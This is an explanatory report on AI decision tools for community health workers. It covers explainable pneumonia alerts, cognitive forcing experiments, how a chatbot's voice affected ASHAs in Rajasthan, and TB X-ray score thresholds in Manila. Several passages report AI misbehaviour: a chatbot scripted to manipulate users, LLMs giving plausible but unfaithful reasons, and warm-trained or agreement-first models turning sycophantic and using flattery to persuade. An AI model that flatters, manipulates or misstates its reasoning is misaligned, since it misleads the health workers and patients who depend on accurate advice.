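Many clinical alerts look something like this:

> Pneumonia: high risk. Key factors: respiratory rate, chest, temperature.

The worker can't tell from this alert what breathing rate the app used or what rate would count as too fast. Here is an untested illustration of the same alert, with each reason rewritten as an observation she can repeat.

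> Refer this child to the health centre today. The app flagged possible pneumonia.  
> You entered 62 breaths a minute. For a 2-year-old, 40 or more is fast. Count again for a full minute while the child is calm.  
> You entered that the lower chest pulls in when the child breathes in. Lift the shirt and look again.  
> You entered "no cough", which is a sign against pneumonia. Ask the mother again.  
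> Nobody has entered whether the child is drinking. Offer a drink now.  
> If anything has changed, call the nurse before you cancel the referral. If the child cannot drink, leave for the health centre at once.

A worker who typed 62 when she meant 26 would probably notice it here. She can also check the cut-off of 40, the World Health Organization's for children aged one to five, against her printed protocol. The alert's instructions are to recount once and then make a phone call, because a worker who keeps counting until she gets the number she expects isn't really checking.

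The reasons shown also have to be the ones the app used. An app built on a fixed decision tree can simply show the branches it followed, but an LLM can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer.

An accurate reason can support a wrong conclusion. The child may be breathing fast because of malaria, and a worker who recounts the breaths and gets 62 again may become more confident in the wrong diagnosis. Warren and colleagues warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive, so the alert includes a sign that points against the diagnosis. A programme could test whether workers catch such errors by giving them some cases in which every listed observation is correct but the diagnosis is wrong.

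The approach works only for things the worker can see, count or ask about. If software detects a faint shadow on an X-ray, the worker can't confirm it by observing the patient and needs a second reader or another test.

### Making people decide first or wait

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think it through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

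The best-known test with AI advice is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The researchers recruited online workers in the United States, most with some college education, and analysed results from 199. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

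Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table combines these three forcing designs because the experiment found no clear difference between them.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
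| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced the damage from wrong advice by a little under half, a substantial effect, but accuracy across all meals barely changed. The figures imply that people with forcing were slightly less accurate when the AI was right (about 67% against 72%), although that gap could be due to chance.

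If the gap is real, forcing suits weak tools better than strong ones. Accuracy rose 19 points when the advice was wrong and fell about five points when it was right. By the break-even test used for overrides, forcing therefore raises overall accuracy only when the tool is right less than about 79% of the time (19/24). With a tool that is right 90% of the time, it would lower accuracy by 2.6 points. It could still be worthwhile for a "no referral" output, where a child may die if an error is missed.

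Buçinca and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong advice in the designs they liked and trusted less, so a programme that chose its design from a satisfaction survey could easily pick the wrong one. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others on the full task of choosing both ingredients, but it helped both groups about equally on the simpler task of finding the ingredient to remove. This is a modest reason to ask a tired worker one simple question instead of several.

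Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people in the United States planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them. Those who got no warning followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations. A warning at the right moment cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to reply to the warning in writing, the rate was not clearly different from the rate with no warning. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The paper also cites a study by Vejandla and colleagues on decisions about mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing failed to protect people from a biased AI.

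In the Kano trial, the CHEWs' discernment was low even though they drafted a plan before seeing any advice. This offers little support for having workers decide first, but the trial had no comparison group that saw the advice straight away, so discernment might have been even lower without the draft.

Telling people which outputs to examine may work better than slowing down every decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on ratings from three other LLMs. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points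 higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is a promising result in a medical task, but CHWs may not benefit as much. A physician who sees a red light can work out what is wrong with the advice, whereas a CHW may need someone to call. She might also think the red light refers to the child, since the women in Uttar Pradesh associated red with danger. Other LLMs also can't catch an error that comes from a fact nobody typed in.

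### The cost in a queue

If 40 feverish children come to a clinic in one morning, a 30-second pause for each adds 20 minutes to the worker's day, and a one-minute recount of each child's breathing adds 40 minutes. The delay can harm children, because the sickest may be last in the queue.

Explanations also take time. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that they led professionals to think for longer when they disagreed with the model. The extra time is worthwhile if the disagreement is about something important, but a busy worker can avoid the delay by agreeing.

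The clinic could save most of this time by asking for a recount only when it might change the decision. If that applied to four of the 40 children, the recounts would take four minutes. A blank 30-second wait is harder to justify because it gives the worker no new information, and she may spend it calling in the next patient. *Who Does What?* also cites evidence that cognitive forcing can worsen overreliance and contribute to "alert fatigue", where staff see so many prompts that they stop paying attention to them.

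Extra time is easier to justify on a home visit, where there is usually no queue and a minute spent counting breaths is very little compared with a three-hour trip to the health centre.

### When a first judgement becomes evidence

Asking a worker to write down her own view before she sees the AI's output creates a record that others can use against her. Nobody seems to have studied how often such records are used this way.

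Suppose a worker writes that a child is "very ill, needs referral", the app shows "no referral", and she follows the app. If the child dies, the record shows that she abandoned a correct judgment. If she refers the child anyway and it turns out to be a cold, the record shows that she ignored the app and cost the family a day's wages. Even when the app corrects her mistake and the child gets the right care, her manager could count the mistake against her.

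A worker who understands this will write something vague or guess the app's answer, and either would defeat the purpose of asking her first.

Deleting the first judgement after the visit would remove the danger, but also the worker's proof that she raised the alarm. It may be better to ask her for observations instead of a diagnosis. Before the app shows its output, she could count the child's breaths, offer the child a drink and enter what happened. She would then have examined the child without being influenced by the output, and the record would contain facts instead of a guess that somebody could later mark as wrong.

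## Does the voice the tool speaks in change whether workers object?

The tool's voice probably does affect whether workers object, at least when it changes who the advice seems to come from. In an experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues, ASHAs accepted 34 of 36 wrong answers presented as a fellow ASHA's experience, but two of 25 presented under the health department's name. That gap is much bigger than the effect of any explanation or enforced pause covered so far. But the experiment was small, and there are good reasons to doubt that an official voice would work as well in daily use.

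### The experiment

In August 2024, a researcher met 61 ASHAs one at a time at health centres in rural Rajasthan. None had used an LLM chatbot before. The researcher showed them screenshots of four WhatsApp chatbots, which gave the same information with different names, pictures and wording.

| Version | Picture | Start of its answer about BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A robot | "The BCG vaccine should be given at birth" |
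| Peer statistics | A group of ASHAs | "84% ASHAs in your block give BCG at birth" |
| Peer story | An ASHA holding a card | "Radhika, an ASHA in your area, said BCG should be given at birth" |
| Official | The health department's emblem | "As per Health Department guidelines, BCG must be given at birth" |

Each ASHA first saw the chatbots in pairs and picked the one she preferred. She then read four questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and decided whether she would follow the advice. Two questions were clear-cut, such as when to give a vaccine. The other two were ambiguous because the official answer could be hard to carry out. In one, a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family resists. The right answer, based on ASHA training guides, was to keep counselling the family, and the wrong one was to stop. About half of the chatbots' answers were wrong.

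The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Version | Clear-cut: right answers followed | Clear-cut: wrong answers followed | Ambiguous: right answers followed | Ambiguous: wrong answers followed | Preference comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 of 11 (82%) | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 14 (86%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 22 of 61 |
| Peer statistics | 13 of 15 (87%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 10 of 14 (71%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 36 of 61 |
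| Peer story | 9 of 12 (75%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 15 of 16 (94%) | 16 of 16 (100%) | 53 of 61 |
| Official | 19 of 21 (90%) | 1 of 11 (9%) | 16 of 18 (89%) | 1 of 14 (7%) | 11 of 61 |

With the official voice, the ASHAs' discernment was about 81 points on the clear-cut questions and 82 on the ambiguous ones. With the peer story, it was −15 and −6, so they followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though that could be chance. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that ambiguity strengthened the effects of voice. The evidence is weak, because the results for the official voice barely changed and those for the peer story had little room to get worse. Only the results for the peer statistics changed much, and they were based on just 14 or 15 answers in each group.

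If a programme had chosen its chatbot by asking ASHAs which one they liked, it would have picked the peer story, with which they caught two of 36 errors. Outside health care, Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar gap between approval and accuracy. They gave the same model different instructions and then repeatedly pushed it towards wrong answers. It scored 82% when told to put accuracy first and 9% when told to put agreement first, yet people who used the accurate version rated it as less respectful and less satisfying than the flattering ones.

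### Why the ASHAs questioned the official voice

Wadhwa and colleagues think the official voice worked because it was stiff. One ASHA said she already knew the right answer, but the formal style made her slow down and compare, and "that's how I saw the mistake". Another said the wording reminded her of her training days. The peer story had the opposite effect. An ASHA who saw a familiar question answered in a friendly way called her reaction "just a quick yes".

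On the ambiguous questions, some ASHAs treated the story as evidence. One wrong answer said that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. One ASHA had never heard this, but the message claimed that an ASHA from her own health centre had given the advice, so she assumed it was a new rule that she hadn't been trained on.

The interviews also explain why so few ASHAs liked the official voice. One had typed 1,000 vials instead of 100 while entering vaccine data. When she apologised to her supervisor and asked how to fix it, he scolded her in front of 15 other ASHAs and told her she should leave the job if she couldn't do something so simple. She stopped asking about her mistakes. She liked the peer story because it described other ASHAs who had made similar mistakes. Another ASHA said the official chatbot "felt like it was checking me instead of helping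 me".

Several ASHAs said they would ask the friendly chatbot about menstruation or family planning but would feel judged if they asked the official one. Workers might therefore catch more errors with the official voice but ask fewer questions, a drawback that the follow-or-reject decisions can't measure.

The only evidence that the ASHAs slowed down is what they said afterwards, since the paper reports no response times. Another plausible explanation is that the wrong official answers misquoted the health department to women it had trained. An ASHA can compare "the guidelines say this" with what she remembers of the guidelines. She cannot check whether another ASHA really stopped counselling a family, and the story could be true even if stopping was a mistake.

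This explanation fits especially well with the finding that the ASHAs rejected only about one in ten right answers. If the official voice had simply made them more cautious, they should have rejected more right answers as well as wrong ones. They seem to have recognised which answers were wrong.

If so, the official voice may help only with questions the worker could have answered herself. The researchers took their questions from ASHA training materials. An ASHA with a question her training never covered has nothing to compare the answer with, and the department's name might make her more likely to accept it, as the health ministry's name seems to have done for one ASHABot user.

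### Would the ASHAs' overrides have helped?

The break-even test, *h*/(*h* + *f*), gives these limits for the clear-cut questions:

| Version | Wrong answers rejected (*h*) | Right answers rejected (*f*) | Overriding helps if the tool is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44% | 18% | 71% of the time |
| Peer statistics | 43% | 13% | 76% |
| Peer story | 10% | 25% | 29% |
| Official | 91% | 10% | 90% |

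With the peer story, the ASHAs' overrides would do more harm than good in any realistic programme, because they would help only if the tool were right less than 29% of the time, and nobody should deploy such a tool. With the official voice, the overrides would help with any tool that is right less than about 90% of the time, which includes many that a programme might use.

If a tool is right 80% of the time, ASHAs who responded as they did in the experiment would make the right decision about 91% of the time with the official voice, 74% with the neutral one and 62% with the peer story. If the tool is right 92% of the time, like the best model in the Rwandan exercise, even with the official voice they would be right slightly less often (90.5%) than if they followed every answer (92%).

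These thresholds depend on very few answers. If the ASHAs had rejected three right answers from the official chatbot instead of two, its threshold would be 86% instead of 90%. The peer story's low threshold looks a little more reliable, because combining the clear-cut and ambiguous questions gives almost the same figure (28%).

The test also counts every error equally. Wadhwa and colleagues argue that rejecting right advice does less harm than following wrong advice, because the worker falls back on her training, supervisor and peers. Their argument is reasonable for a question about vaccine timing but not for triage, where a worker who rejects correct advice to refer may leave a very sick child at home.

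### Reasons for caution

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the peer story and the official voice, but it makes the size of the gap uncertain. Following 1 wrong answer out of 11 is compatible with a true rate as high as 41%, and following 18 out of 20 is compatible with a rate as low as 68%.

The mix of questions is a bigger worry. Each type of scenario had only five questions, which the researchers assigned at random, so the official chatbot may by chance have been assigned wrong answers that were easier to spot. There is also a small discrepancy in the counts. According to the paper, each ASHA judged every version once, which should give 61 decisions per version, but the percentages imply 58 for two versions and 64 for the other two.

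The setting was also artificial. The ASHAs read one message at a time, with no patient waiting or family listening, and could not ask follow-up questions. Reading an official-looking message in front of a researcher may have felt like answering an exam question, which would encourage anyone to look for the mistake.

Sehgal and colleagues show that a live conversation can change how an ASHA uses what she knows. They had an actor phone ASHAs and pose as a woman seeking family planning advice. In one call, the actor played the mother of a nine-month-old and asked twice whether another pregnancy now could be harmful. Both times the ASHA said it wouldn't be, yet in an interview soon afterwards she correctly explained the risks of getting pregnant again too soon. A worker who can spot a wrong answer in a quiet room may miss it while she is talking to a family.

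All the ASHAs worked in rural Rajasthan, and the sessions took place more than two years ago, when chatbots were new to them. Workers elsewhere may see their health department differently, and ASHAs who have since used chatbots for months may react differently to all four voices.

### What other studies of tone have found

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with other health workers, but several studies have tested related changes on the general public. They suggest that the sound of a voice matters less than what it claims.

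In *What's the Difference?* (2026), Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues had 81 people diagnose fictional patients and then listen to an AI recommendation in either a human-like or a machine-like voice. People changed their diagnosis in 46% of cases when the AI disagreed with them and in 1% when it agreed. The type of voice made no clear difference, but the estimate for changed diagnoses was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. Listeners did find the human-like voice warmer and more trustworthy. Agreement also raised people's confidence by about one point on a seven-point scale, whereas disagreement barely lowered it. The worry is that a worker who has made the same mistake as the tool could become more confident in it.

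The evidence on confident wording is mixed. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites several earlier papers as evidence that a confident tone raises trust even in wrong answers. But Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found that tone had little influence on 115 people who rated 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether they would seek a second opinion. The study is weak evidence because the researchers did not vary tone, accuracy and disclaimers independently.

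Claims of authority have clearer effects, but they don't always make people more careful. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults health advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People rated the human nurse's advice as more credible. Those who were more sceptical of medicine tended to see the human nurse as less competent and the AI nurse as more competent, which suggests that an official voice could backfire with workers who distrust officials. But these ratings may not match how people behave. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment that people judged AI advisers more trustworthy than human ones, yet neither kind of adviser changed how they decided on a donation.

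A study in Bangalore suggests the opposite of the one in Rajasthan. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed 100 adults two chatbots' advice on a cold, a child's diarrhoea and a headache. One chatbot followed clinical guidelines, while the other recommended treatments that are common in India but go against the guidelines, such as antibiotics for a cold. Overall, 54% preferred the chatbot that overtreated, rising to 72% among people who had not studied beyond grade 12. Some said it sounded more like a doctor, although the conversations were nearly identical apart from the treatment. Here, sounding authoritative helped bad advice gain acceptance. The results may differ because the ASHAs had training to compare the advice with, while most of these participants did not.

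A short reason helped a great deal. Another 100 people saw the same overtreating chatbot next to one that followed the guidelines and explained its advice, for example by saying that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds. This time, 85% preferred the correct chatbot.

A persona can also change the advice itself. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote all the answers in advance, so every version had the same content, but a live model might change the content along with the voice. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write more warmly, and the models' error rate on medical questions rose by 8.6 percentage points. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was about 11 points higher than the originals'. Three of the models were also retrained to be cold and concise,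 and they did about as well as before or better. All five models are old by now, and newer ones may handle warmth better. Still, a live chatbot that imitates a friendly colleague could make more mistakes and also make them harder for workers to reject.

Sorin and Klang (2026) propose an experiment in *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI* that would help settle this question. Clinicians would judge a case, see right or wrong advice in either neutral or empathic language, and judge the case again. The Rajasthan experiment was similar but didn't ask the ASHAs for their own answers first, so it can't show how often the peer story led them to abandon a correct answer.

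### Once workers trust the official voice

If the official voice works because it is unfamiliar, its effect should fade as workers get used to it. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen, and that the voice could also gain legitimacy with repeated use. Either change would probably make workers check less, as ASHABot's users did over time.

Workers would be more likely to stay alert if they learned when the tool had been wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation trusted a consistently wrong assistant 21% of the time and a consistently right one 67% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the right one 38%. Flattery was the tactic most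 closely associated with successful persuasion.

A CHW, like the people without feedback, often doesn't find out which answers were wrong. If she advises a family to stay home and the child recovers, she may never learn that the advice was wrong and the child was lucky. A programme that uses an official voice could repeat the follow-or-reject exercise every few months to check whether its workers still catch as many wrong answers, and tell them afterwards which answers were wrong.

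### Invented colleagues and invented endorsements

At the end of each session, the researchers told the ASHAs that Radhika wasn't real, that the figure of 84% of ASHAs in the block was made up, and that the health department hadn't endorsed the answers. They also told them which answers had been wrong. ASHAs using a chatbot in their daily work would not get these corrections.

Inventing a colleague makes a message friendlier, but it also leads an ASHA to give weight to experience that nobody had. ASHAs have good reason to listen to each other, because another ASHA knows which families will refuse and how far away the hospital is. An ASHA can also complain to a real colleague whose advice turns out badly. Wadhwa and colleagues themselves warn against systems that imitate peers without the accountability real peers have.

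An invented endorsement is just as bad. Suppose software automatically adds "As per Health Department guidelines" to every answer an LLM writes. If the guidelines are sound, the label will usually be false when the answer is wrong, so it misleads the worker when she most needs a warning. It also makes it harder to object, because a worker who rejects the answer appears to be defying her department instead of correcting software.

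In the experiment, the official voice protected ASHAs because they noticed that the advice attributed to the department was wrong. A programme can't responsibly rely on workers noticing such errors, since each false claim also gives them a reason to doubt the department's real guidance.

### Switching voices by situation

Wadhwa and colleagues propose that chatbots change their voice to suit the situation. A chatbot would use peer stories when a worker is exploring a topic or new to the tool. It would switch to the official voice, with a guideline citation, when she seems about to act, for example when she asks about a dose or a referral. They also suggest combining the two by following a story about Radhika with a statement that the guidelines agree.

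The proposal would let workers feel free to ask questions and still be careful with important decisions, but it fits poorly with some of the paper's own results. The less experienced ASHAs followed 97% of the peer story's advice, so giving new users that voice would show the most misleading version to the workers it misleads most easily. The chatbot would also have to predict what the worker is about to do. One ASHA had an underweight newborn in front of her when she asked ASHABot what sounds like a general question, "What should a baby this age weigh?"

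Nobody has tested the combined message either. It starts with the peer story, so workers might accept it just as quickly. It is also honest only if Radhika exists and the guidelines agree.

A simpler option is to keep one plain, polite voice and give the worker a real guideline to compare the answer with. For the BCG question, that might look like this:

> Give BCG at birth. If the baby missed it, you can give it until the baby turns one.  
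> The vaccination schedule says: (exact sentence and page number).  
> Software wrote this answer. If it doesn't match the schedule or your training, check with your ANM before you act.

This message is untested too. It would need software that copies the sentence from the document instead of having the model generate it, and someone to keep the document up to date. Workers may also check a polite message less than they checked the stiff official one. But the worker could look up the page herself, and if she objected, it would be to the software's answer and not to her department or a colleague.

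## How are tuberculosis X-ray scores turned into referrals, and who can overrule them?

Programme managers choose the CAD score threshold for sending someone for a sputum test, and the operator who takes the X-ray usually can't change the threshold or the score. In screening programmes in Manila and rural Nigeria, however, people with symptoms got the test whatever their score, and in Manila a radiologist could also refer someone the software had cleared.

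### From X-ray to laboratory test

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, ran the Manila programme with the city's health department in Tondo, a poor and extremely crowded district. The programme is unusually well documented, and *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes each step.

Anyone aged 15 or over could visit a truck with a digital X-ray machine, where staff asked about symptoms and took a chest X-ray. From November 2022, computer-aided detection software called CAD4TB gave each X-ray a score from 0 to 100 and a heatmap. People whose X-rays scored at or above the threshold gave sputum on site. The samples went to city laboratories every day for an Xpert test, and staff contacted anyone who tested positive.

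Anyone who reported a cough of two weeks or more, coughing up blood, fever, weight loss or night sweats gave sputum for the test even if their score was low. This is a good way to build disagreement with the score into the workflow, because a worker who hears about night sweats can follow the rule without having to notice that the score is wrong or defend her doubts to a supervisor.

Radiologists used to read every X-ray, but after the software was introduced they read only those that scored at or above the threshold. This finding comes from *Implementing computer-aided detection for TB active case finding* (Phillips, Galvan and colleagues, 2026), a companion study based on interviews and observation.

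| Score | Symptoms | Sputum test | Radiologist reads the X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the threshold | Yes or no | Yes | Yes |
| Below the threshold | Yes | Yes | No |
| Below the threshold | No | No | No |

People in the bottom row went straight to the exit. Some of them probably had tuberculosis, since the disease often causes no obvious symptoms. The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) cites a national survey in India in which more than 40% of people with confirmed tuberculosis did not report the usual symptoms. The symptom rule can't catch these cases, and radiologists can't either because they never see the X-rays.

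Staff had to learn that referral for a test depended on the score, not the heatmap. Some found the heatmap useful for locating an abnormality, but others were puzzled when X-rays with nearly the same score had very different heatmaps. Phillips and colleagues show two such X-rays, which scored 94 and 95.

### WHO's recommendation and the approved products

The World Health Organization (WHO) says programmes may use CAD "in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over wherever it recommends tuberculosis screening. WHO made this recommendation in 2021 and kept it in a newer guideline (WHO, 2025), but it is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence. A programme can therefore follow WHO's advice without employing anyone who can disagree with the software about an X-ray.

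WHO based its 2021 recommendation on tests of three products. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a repost of WHO's announcement, reports that six products have now met WHO's standards after an independent evaluation. They include CAD4TB and Genki, according to the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI, 2026). WHO still doesn't recommend computer-aided detection for children under 15, and it advises a confirmatory test before anyone starts treatment.

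WHO's approval doesn't make the products interchangeable. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven products on X-rays from 3,901 adults in seven countries who had gone to a clinic after coughing for at least two weeks. With each product's threshold set to find 90% of the people with tuberculosis, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. Out of 1,000 people without the disease, the best product would send about 265 for an unneeded sputum test and the worst about 691.

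CAD4TB came first, and only CAD4TB, qXR and INSIGHT CXR reached the target of 70% specificity. Accuracy varied between countries and groups of patients. Giving each group its own threshold mostly helped, but not for people with HIV, people aged 50 and over, or people who had previously had tuberculosis.

Patients with a long cough are also easier to sort than people who come to community screening, because their disease tends to be more advanced. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, tested CAD4TB on 1,439 people from community screening in South Africa, 501 of whom had tuberculosis. To find 90% of the cases, they had to set the threshold at 5 out of 100, which lowered specificity to 44.9%. The software was less accurate for people with HIV and for people without symptoms, even though finding people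 without symptoms is a main reason to use X-rays.

CAD can still be a reasonable choice. Scott and colleagues estimated that using it to decide who gets an Xpert test would cost 20–53% less per case found and treated than testing everyone, although it would find fewer cases. But a programme can't assume that a product will be as accurate in a market square as it was in a clinic study.

### Why a score of 30 doesn't mean 30%

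A CAD score rates what appears on the X-ray, which is only indirect evidence of whether the patient has tuberculosis. *Implementing AI-enabled chest X-ray for community-based integrated screening* (Okoye, Ilozumba and colleagues, 2026) describes the qXR score as an estimated probability that the X-ray contains findings related to tuberculosis. Scarred lungs may therefore raise the score of a person who was cured years ago, or of a miner who has never had the disease.

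*Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening* tested three products on X-rays of patients with other lung conditions. qXR flagged 29.0% of them as possible tuberculosis, INSIGHT CXR 24.4% and DrAID 2.3%. Among patients with silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust, qXR flagged 90%. Low scores can also mislead. Of 59 X-rays from patients with cancer in the lungs, the products classed between one and five as normal. In Manila, some people who came for screening thought the computer could detect every disease, so they may have taken a low score to mean they were healthy.

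The Manila scores were far from probabilities of disease. Among people who scored 28–31 and gave sputum, 1.5% had a positive Xpert test, compared with 3.5% of those who scored 32–35 and 39% of everyone who scored 60 or above.

The same score can also mean different things in different programmes. Experts advised the Manila team that version 7 of CAD4TB would probably need a lower threshold than version 6. Published accounts of the maker's own threshold for version 7 differ. Carnimeo and colleagues give 60, while Scott and colleagues give 50. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* found that the X-ray equipment affected the accuracy of some products, and a member of the Manila staff warned that a threshold chosen with one X-ray machine doesn't carry over to a different model.

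As with the fever app, the chance that a flagged person is ill also depends on who is being screened. In Delhi's slums, software from Qure.ai, the maker of qXR, flagged 18,377 of 168,568 people. Of those who then took a molecular test, 5.2% had tuberculosis. In Vietnamese district clinics, the figure was 29% among people whose X-rays both qXR and a physician had flagged. The clinics saw sicker people, and the physicians had filtered out many of the software's flags, so the difference is weak evidence of which programme used the software better.

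*User perspectives on the use of X-rays and computer-aided detection for TB* (Barrett, Creswell and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2021 survey of 32 people who ran or worked in tuberculosis projects, 19 of whom used computer-aided detection (CAD). The CAD users rated the importance of the score at 4.74 out of 5, the heatmap at 4.26, and the automated written report at 3.95, the lowest of the five features. But three of the 19 named interpreting the results as a major challenge, which included people mistaking a result for a diagnosis. Most of the 32 were managers, so the survey can't show how often operators made the same mistake.

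A programme could show how many people with a similar score have tuberculosis, which would be more useful than the raw score. Managers soon have these counts because flagged people take an Xpert test within days. In Manila, the screen for a score of 30 could have read "Of 100 people here with a score like this, 1 or 2 have tuberculosis." For a score of 60 or more, the number would have been about 39. Managers would need to update the counts after any change in the software, the X-ray machine or the people they screen.

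### How Manila chose its threshold

Someone who scored 30 and had no symptoms would have given sputum in June 2023 but gone home in July, even with the same X-ray and software, because the threshold had changed.

The team began with 641 X-rays taken before the software arrived. Radiologists had referred 224 of the people X-rayed, or 35%. When the team ran the software on all 641 X-rays, the 224th highest score was 27.03. With a threshold of 27, the software would have referred as many people as the radiologists did, though not necessarily the same ones. The team chose 25 to miss fewer cases at the start.

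Laboratory capacity limited how many people the software could refer. The laboratories could handle about 30 samples a day from its referrals, and the site screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them. More referrals would have delayed everyone's results. Many people in Tondo move often for work, so a patient whose result takes too long may leave before treatment can start.

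In the first two weeks, the software referred 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%. The sample was small enough that the true rate could easily have been below 35%, but the team raised the threshold to 28. The referral rate then stayed at 32–34% for nearly eight months. By then, the team had enough Xpert results to see how few cases it was finding among people who scored at or just above the threshold, and in July 2023 it raised the threshold again, to 32.

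The table uses Carnimeo and colleagues' results for people who scored at least 28. The last column shows how many more tests the programme would need for each additional case, compared with the row above.

| Threshold | Sputum samples | Cases found | Cases missed, out of 340 | Extra tests per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (the maker's, according to the paper) | 639 | 252 | 88 (25.9%) | – |
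| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 26 (7.6%) | 10 |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 7 (2.1%) | 30 |
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | 0 | 57 |

Moving from 28 to 32 saved 402 tests and would have missed seven of the 340 confirmed cases. The maker's threshold would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases, which the team considered unacceptable. (The paper's discussion puts the loss at 15.5%, but that figure covers only the step from 50 to 60.)

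Whether 57 tests is too many to find one person with tuberculosis depends on what else the laboratory could do with them, and people could reasonably disagree. A nurse who thinks the threshold is too high can cite the seven cases, and a laboratory manager can cite the 402 tests. With a default threshold and no local results, both would have little evidence. Of the 12 programmes that told Barrett and colleagues where their threshold came from, five had started with the manufacturer's, and only three of those had adjusted it.

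### What nobody measured below the threshold

The 340 tuberculosis cases at the Manila site include only people who scored 28 or more and took the test. Most people who scored lower never gave sputum, so nobody knows how many of them had the disease. Carnimeo and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96–97% for the thresholds they used, but that can't be the share of all cases at the site that those thresholds caught.

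The software could have missed many cases. While the threshold was 28, the programme screened 7,994 people, and about 5,400 of them scored below it. The software's referrals led to 392 positive tests. If 1% (an invented figure) of the people with lower scores had tuberculosis, that would be another 54 cases, or about one in eight of the total. Some of those people would have been tested anyway because they had symptoms.

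One of the 53 people who scored just below the threshold (24–27) and gave sputum tested positive. That is 1.9%, about the same as for scores of 28–31, but with so few people the true rate could be close to zero or as high as 10%.

After the threshold rose from 28 to 32, cases found per 100 people screened fell from 4.9 to 4.2. This was a 14% drop, compared with the loss of about 2% expected from the earlier data. Chance could explain much of the difference. The programme may also have been screening healthier people by then, since the referral rate fell further than the higher threshold alone would explain.

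A programme could estimate how many cases it misses by testing a random sample of people below the threshold. Testing one in 20 of the 5,400 people below it would have taken 270 tests, fewer than the programme saved by moving the threshold to 32. The sample might include only a few cases, but it would show whether the share of cases missed was closer to 2% or 20%. WHO's tropical disease research programme publishes a more rigorous method for setting thresholds, but it requires a full research study, which Carnimeo and colleagues consider impractical for some programmes.

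### Who could overrule the software in Manila

Besides using the symptom rule, staff could contest the software by pushing for a different threshold, and a radiologist could refer a patient despite a low score.

One staff member said the team was lucky to have a radiologist who could disagree with the software and "refer it anyway". The programme's definitions allow for such referrals, but neither paper reports how many there were. They were probably rare, because X-rays below the threshold no longer went to the radiologist. The radiologists mostly read X-rays of people who were already getting a sputum test, where the software's likely error was a false alarm, and seldom saw those on which it might have missed tuberculosis. Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 made this worse, because people who scored in between lost both the test and the radiologist's reading.

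One staff member said the only thing they would want was "the power… to have the patient tested" when someone scored below the threshold, but then reconsidered, saying "it uses resources, so maybe not." Phillips and colleagues report that staff who used to decide on referrals still felt responsible for what happened to patients and wanted to be able to override the software in both directions.

The programme could have given them some of that power by reserving two of its 30 daily tests for people whom staff were worried about. Only about one in 57 of these tests would need to be positive to find cases at the same rate as tests of people who scored between 28 and 32. A mistaken override would use up one test, and the result would show within days whether the doubt was justified. That makes it much safer than overriding an app's advice about a sick child, where the worker's decision may be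 final.

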